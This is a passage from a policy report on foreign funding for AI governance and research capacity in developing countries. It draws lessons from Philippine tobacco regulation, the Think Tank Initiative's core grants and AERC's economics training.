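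India has since tightened the rules for all subjects. Human Rights Watch's *India new foreign funding rules tighten control over civil society* (2026) describes a fixed list of activities permitted for foreign-funded groups. Awareness work on constitutional rights or civic participation must be "strictly non-political". An Indian AI group with American money could probably still teach machine learning but might risk its licence by campaigning for an AI law. It would have more freedom than a group in China, where foreign non-profits must register with the police or have an approved local partner.

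### How AI governance differs

Few people dispute that smoking is deadly, and WHO and others attribute more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco. Philippine lawmakers still accused their country's FDA of waging war on a legitimate industry. There is less agreement about the harms of AI, because some of those that most concern regulators' likely donors have not happened. A Kenyan regulator that used Californian money to prepare for loss of control over AI would be easier to attack than one that used it to check a hospital's chatbot.

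Governments also agree much less about what to do about AI than about tobacco. Members of the AI safety institutes' network share some testing methods, but they have no equivalent of the tobacco treaty or MPOWER. A donor that pays for new AI rules can therefore seem to be imposing its own ideas. It could reduce this problem by paying only for work that a country has already promised, such as the safety standards in Kenya's national strategy. The regulator could then point to a domestic mandate, although a national strategy is easier to abandon than a treaty.

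AI companies have the money to oppose a foreign-funded regulator, and governments want their investment. There does not yet seem to be a documented AI case like the Philippine one, perhaps because few poorer countries have an AI regulator to attack. The donors themselves could also cause more trouble than Bloomberg did. At the hearings, Marcoleta wanted to be sure that Bloomberg owned no business that competed with e-cigarettes. A regulator funded by the OpenAI Foundation would be taking money from a large shareholder in OpenAI, one of the main companies the regulator might investigate.

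The tobacco comparison is weakest on relations with industry. Tobacco control is meant to shrink the industry's sales, so governments can reasonably keep companies away from health policy. Kenya, by contrast, wants a larger AI industry. A regulator that tests advanced models also often needs developers to give it access, so a complete ban on contact with AI companies would make its work harder. Rules on disclosure, gifts and later employment would be easier to adopt from tobacco control.

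A regulator could also use its own budget to pay the people who research and write its rules, and use foreign grants for equipment or general training. By the time of the inquiry, this would have cost the Philippine FDA little. It spent 3.5 million pesos on temporary staff over the whole project, less than 1% of the 500 to 600 million pesos it was then collecting in fees each year. However, it needed the budget department's permission to spend that income.

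## Think tanks: what long-term core funding achieved

Donors can also support policy research outside government by funding local think tanks, usually for specific projects. From 2008 to 2019, the Think Tank Initiative (TTI) instead gave think tanks in Africa, Latin America and South Asia core funding, which they could spend as they chose. Through an older programme, the African Economic Research Consortium (AERC), which started in 1988, donors have paid to train economists at African universities. Neither programme was about AI, but both tried to build the kind of local expertise that an AI regulator would need.

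### How the Think Tank Initiative spent its money

IDRC, the Canadian agency that helps fund the African Hub in Cape Town, managed the Think Tank Initiative (TTI). IDRC's president at the time, David Malone, said in an IDRC announcement that international donors kept investing in Western policy research and sometimes forgot local think tanks. Even so, two American foundations, Hewlett and Gates, contributed 62% of TTI's total funding of CAD 211.7 million (about US$190 million), according to *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019). IDRC and the British, Norwegian and Dutch governments gave the rest.

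The Think Tank Initiative (TTI) chose only 28 think tanks in Latin America and South Asia from more than 300 proposals, according to Research Money's *IDRC contributes to The Think Tank Initiative*. It was supporting 49 think tanks in 2011–12, according to its *Enabling Success* (2012). All of them had to reapply for the second phase, which began in 2014, and the evaluation of that phase covers 43 think tanks in 20 countries.

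The second-phase grants averaged about CAD 1.4 million over five years, or roughly CAD 275,000 a year. Together they made up about 59% of donor funding for that phase. The rest presumably paid for training, networks, regional advisers and administration.

A grant could cover up to 30% of a think tank's budget. Suppose a think tank in Accra spends $1 million a year. It gets $300,000 from a core grant and $700,000 from seven equal-sized projects, whose donors let it spend 10% of their money on overheads.

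| Cost | Paid by projects | Paid by core grant |
|---|---|---|
| Research that donors have ordered | $630,000 | 0 |
| Director, accounts, rent and internet | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Senior researchers' time for supervising and reviewing | 0 | $110,000 |
| A study that no donor has ordered | 0 | $70,000 |
| Communications officer | 0 | $40,000 |
| Total | $700,000 | $300,000 |

If the core grant ended, the think tank could drop the study and lay off the communications officer, but it would still need $80,000 for running costs. At 10% overheads, it would have to win another $800,000 of projects to cover them. That would more than double its project work and leave its senior researchers little time to supervise anyone.

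Two Indian grantees used core money to start work that attracted wider attention. The Centre for Policy Research began analysing large data sets, and the Centre for Budget and Governance Accountability began studying education budgets.

### What the evaluation found

Christoplos and colleagues interviewed staff at a sample of 13 think tanks in three rounds over three years. They also spoke to the directors of all 43. In the last round, in 2018, they held more than 120 interviews, 37 of them with outside observers. They had hoped to measure change against a numerical baseline, but TTI's monitoring data were not good enough, so they relied heavily on what the think tanks told them.

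The evaluation had no comparison group, such as applicants that had narrowly missed a place. It also covered only the second phase, so it left out think tanks that TTI dropped in 2014. That omission probably makes the programme look somewhat more successful than it was.

Half of the 40 think tanks that the evaluators could classify had grown quickly or changed fundamentally. A third had consolidated their position, and about a sixth had mainly survived.

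The most convincing effect of core funding was on staff. Think tanks used the money to raise salaries, offer longer contracts and pay for degrees. Some bought health insurance or air conditioning, which staff valued too. The Ethiopian Development Research Institute sent promising junior researchers to study abroad and gave those who returned considerable freedom to choose their projects. Those who returned said they stayed despite low pay because of this freedom, though researchers who had left might have given a different account. The institute found it harder to persuade women than men to come back. At a few think tanks, the training also made staff more attractive to richer employers.

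The evidence on research quality is weaker. The evaluators rated about half of the publications they reviewed as good or high quality and the rest as acceptable. Many did not explain their methods properly, and a few made claims that went beyond their data. The ratings cover work at the end of the programme, so they don't measure how much quality had improved. Some improvement is plausible, because more think tanks had introduced peer review and some had hired research coordinators.

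TTI also ran its own surveys of officials and others who use policy research. The results did not generally match the evaluators' view of which think tanks had improved. Christoplos and colleagues suggest that respondents were remembering older work, or cared about different qualities. That may be right, but the think tanks may also have improved less than their staff believed.

Evidence of policy influence was rarer. Only two of the research and communication projects that the evaluators studied in detail had directly influenced policy, according to the think tanks that ran them. The evaluators judged that five had not yet had any influence. Most of the others had contributed to a debate or given campaigners useful evidence.

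One success came from El Salvador, where the government proposed a pension reform in February 2016 and wanted parliament to approve it within 60 days. FUSADES, a think tank whose communications TTI had helped improve, joined a coalition against the bill and posted short videos and messages almost daily. In September 2017 parliament unanimously passed a version that met the coalition's main objections. But workers, pensioners and businesses had also opposed the original bill, so it is hard to know how much difference FUSADES made.

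The evaluators thought it would be inappropriate to credit TTI directly with policy changes, and that failures to influence policy should not count against its approach. Both positions are understandable, since a change of government can ruin years of good work, but together they mean that no policy result could have counted for or against the programme. So the evaluation is better evidence that core funding strengthened organisations than that it changed laws.

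### After the grants ended

TTI aimed to make its grantees sustainable as well as better at research. *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* (Taylor, 2022) describes the programme from the funders' side as helping more than 40 organisations along "a pathway to sustainability". IDRC's own assessments suggest that most made little progress. Since joining, four grantees had become less financially risky, four had become riskier, and 35 had stayed at the same level. Christoplos and colleagues point out that other funding had become harder to find, so staying at the same level was an achievement for some.

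By early 2019 some think tanks were already taking more consultancy work or losing senior staff. At least two no longer employed any national staff with a doctorate. The Institute of Policy Studies of Sri Lanka was in a much better position because it already had an endowment. TTI's grants had let it leave the endowment untouched for a decade, by the end of which the fund could cover all its core operating costs. Another grantee regretted not having started an endowment when TTI began.

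TTI told its grantees from the start that it would end after ten years. Its donors hoped others would adopt the same model and take over, but donors generally moved away from core funding during the decade. Several directors said nobody had consulted them about the final phase, and one admitted they had not asked to take part.

It is unclear what happened to the grantees' budgets after 2019, but a later survey about the end of USAID funding gives some idea of which think tanks are vulnerable when a donor leaves. On Think Tanks' *When donors leave* reports no statistically significant relationship between the reported harm and either staff numbers or turnover. The think tank's subject mattered more. Those working on gender, governance, justice, peace and security were more likely to suffer, while those working on technology reported much less disruption. This reflected USAID's priorities,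 so an AI policy institute could be just as vulnerable if its own donors lost interest in AI.

### Training economists at African universities

AERC, based in Nairobi, works with universities to offer master's degrees and doctorates in economics. It helps set their curricula and runs shared courses in subjects that a single department could not afford to teach. Bhorat and Hoekman (2024), in *AERC Evaluation Report*, count 4,259 graduates between 2008 and 2023, about 400 of them with doctorates. About 70% were men.

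The training was cheap compared with AI safety fellowships. AERC raised about $192 million in those years. If it spent 40–45% of its budget on graduate training throughout, the share Bhorat and Hoekman report, each graduate cost it about $18,000 to $20,000. AI Safety South Africa budgeted slightly more than that for one fellow for three months. Universities and governments also pay for AERC students, so the full cost is higher, but the students leave with a degree.

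It is unclear what share of these graduates stayed in Africa. Bhorat and Hoekman cite a 2022 study that traced graduates' careers as evidence that the degrees benefited the students, but they do not say where the graduates live. They note that many went on to work in African governments, central banks and universities. The World Economic Forum's *Does economics have an Africa problem?* (2015) reports that AERC's alumni included central bank governors in several countries and more than one head of a major African university, but these examples do not show how many alumni reached such senior posts.

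A Kenyan scheme offers better evidence. Over ten years it supported 188 students and required them to work at the National Treasury for three years after a master's degree or five after a doctorate (AERC, 2022). By 2021, 74 master's graduates had started this service and 36 had completed it. The Treasury then employed 25 of those 36 as economists. Some of the others may have wanted to stay but found no vacancy. A ministry that needs AI specialists could use a similar arrangement if it had permanent posts to offer graduates afterwards.

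AERC's own claims are much larger. In an annual report, its chairman called Africa's economic transformation "by-and-large AERC's story". Inflation and debt did fall in much of the continent after the early 1990s, and good economists in central banks probably helped. But in Bhorat and Hoekman's figures, average inflation in East Africa fell from 17.6% in 1990–94 to 4.4% in 2000–04, then rose to 12.6% in 2013–22. AERC was training more economists by then, so other causes must have mattered a great deal.

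Donors may have shaped the economics that AERC promoted. Its early work concentrated on inflation, debt and other macroeconomic issues that also concerned lenders such as the World Bank. The World Bank has a seat on AERC's board, and any donor that commits at least $100,000 in core funding can become a member. But a separate committee, made up largely of academics, sets the research agenda. African finance ministries also had their own reasons to care about inflation, which in the early 1990s averaged more than 11% in every part of the continent and over 900% in Central Africa. This evidence doesn't show whether AERC would have chosen different topics without its donors.

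Donors' influence is clearer in what they have stopped paying for. AERC's total income fell from at least $13 million a year in 2008–2013 to about $10 million in 2019–2023, and its core funding also fell. Bhorat and Hoekman recommend spending less on degrees and more on research projects and short courses, partly because donors are readier to fund these. They also argue that African universities can now train more economists themselves. But they accept that the degree programmes work and that some countries still badly need them. If AERC follows their advice, its donors will have changed its priorities through what they fund, without instructing it to change them.

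### Comparing the two designs

| Design choice | Think Tank Initiative | AERC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of support | Ten years, with a new application halfway | Since 1988, from a changing group of donors |
| Freedom over agenda | Each think tank chose its own topics | A committee sets themes, but some projects follow donors' calls |
| Training | Whatever each think tank chose, including degrees abroad | Degrees at African universities |
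| Governance | Managed from Canada, though each think tank ran itself | A Nairobi secretariat, with African officials and foreign funders on the board |
| Exit | A fixed end date, but no replacement for the money | No fixed end date, and declining core funding |

Christoplos and colleagues concluded that ten years of funding was essential for think tanks that began with few staff or no clear role, and useful but probably not essential for strong ones. They had no comparable group funded for five years, so the exact number of years needed is uncertain. Still, a researcher who starts a doctorate in the first year of a grant may not be ready to lead projects until the sixth or seventh year. The short grants that Latin American AI safety programmes received could not have supported anyone for that long.

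TTI let think tanks choose their own topics but still influenced how they worked. Its regional advisers repeatedly encouraged them to spend more on communications, and by 2013 they were using 18–27% of their core grants for this. Most came to value the communications work. Several directors also valued talking to their adviser, and the evaluators rated this contact above most of TTI's formal training. Some directors could not remember sending anyone to the training. An AI funder could offer similar advice without choosing research topics.

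Local training seems the easiest of AERC's choices to defend. It reached thousands of people and improved courses that other students could take. TTI's approach suited institutes that needed a few specialists quickly, but those institutes' gains depended more on particular people staying.

The evidence on local governance is less favourable to AERC. Bhorat and Hoekman count 37 people in its governing bodies and consider the structure too complicated for AERC to respond quickly to new opportunities. Bhorat has a possible conflict of interest, since he leads a research unit in Cape Town, the kind of national institution that the report wants AERC to work with more, but the criticism could still be right. Local control did bring one important benefit. In 2015 the governors of 12 African central banks announced that they would jointly contribute core funding. It is unclear how much they have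 paid, and AERC's income has still fallen.

Neither programme found a reliable way to replace its donors' money. Some South Asian think tanks took more of their second-phase grant early and relied on it less each year, so that its end would be less abrupt. A donor could build this into a grant from the start and match whatever a think tank saves for an endowment, though saving would leave less to spend on research in the early years.

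### Whether core funding keeps weak institutions alive

A project donor can stop paying for poor work when the project ends, whereas a core grant can support a weak organisation for years. This happened to some extent in TTI, where about a sixth of the think tanks did little more than survive and were still struggling at the end. Stronger applicants might have made better use of their grants.

Christoplos and colleagues reply that nobody could have identified these cases reliably in 2008. Many of the think tanks that changed most had been start-ups or failing institutes, which a cautious donor would have rejected. Some of the survivors also worked under hostile governments, where keeping an independent institute open may be worth the money even if it does not grow. Project funding does not reliably reward quality, since a think tank can survive on it by doing many cheap studies badly.

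The evaluators also found little evidence that think tanks had come to depend on core funding, but they finished just as the grants were ending. Dependence would have been easier to see two or three years later. One grantee had already told them that "our suit became too large", meaning it had grown beyond what it could afford.

AERC's history only partly supports the objection that loyal donors let an institution avoid reform. AERC did not carry out important recommendations from several earlier evaluations, but it also changed little when its income fell.

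TTI's requirement to reapply after the first phase was a reasonable compromise, although most think tanks passed. A stricter funder could check whether a think tank had kept its senior researchers, published its methods and found other income, while still letting it choose its own topics.
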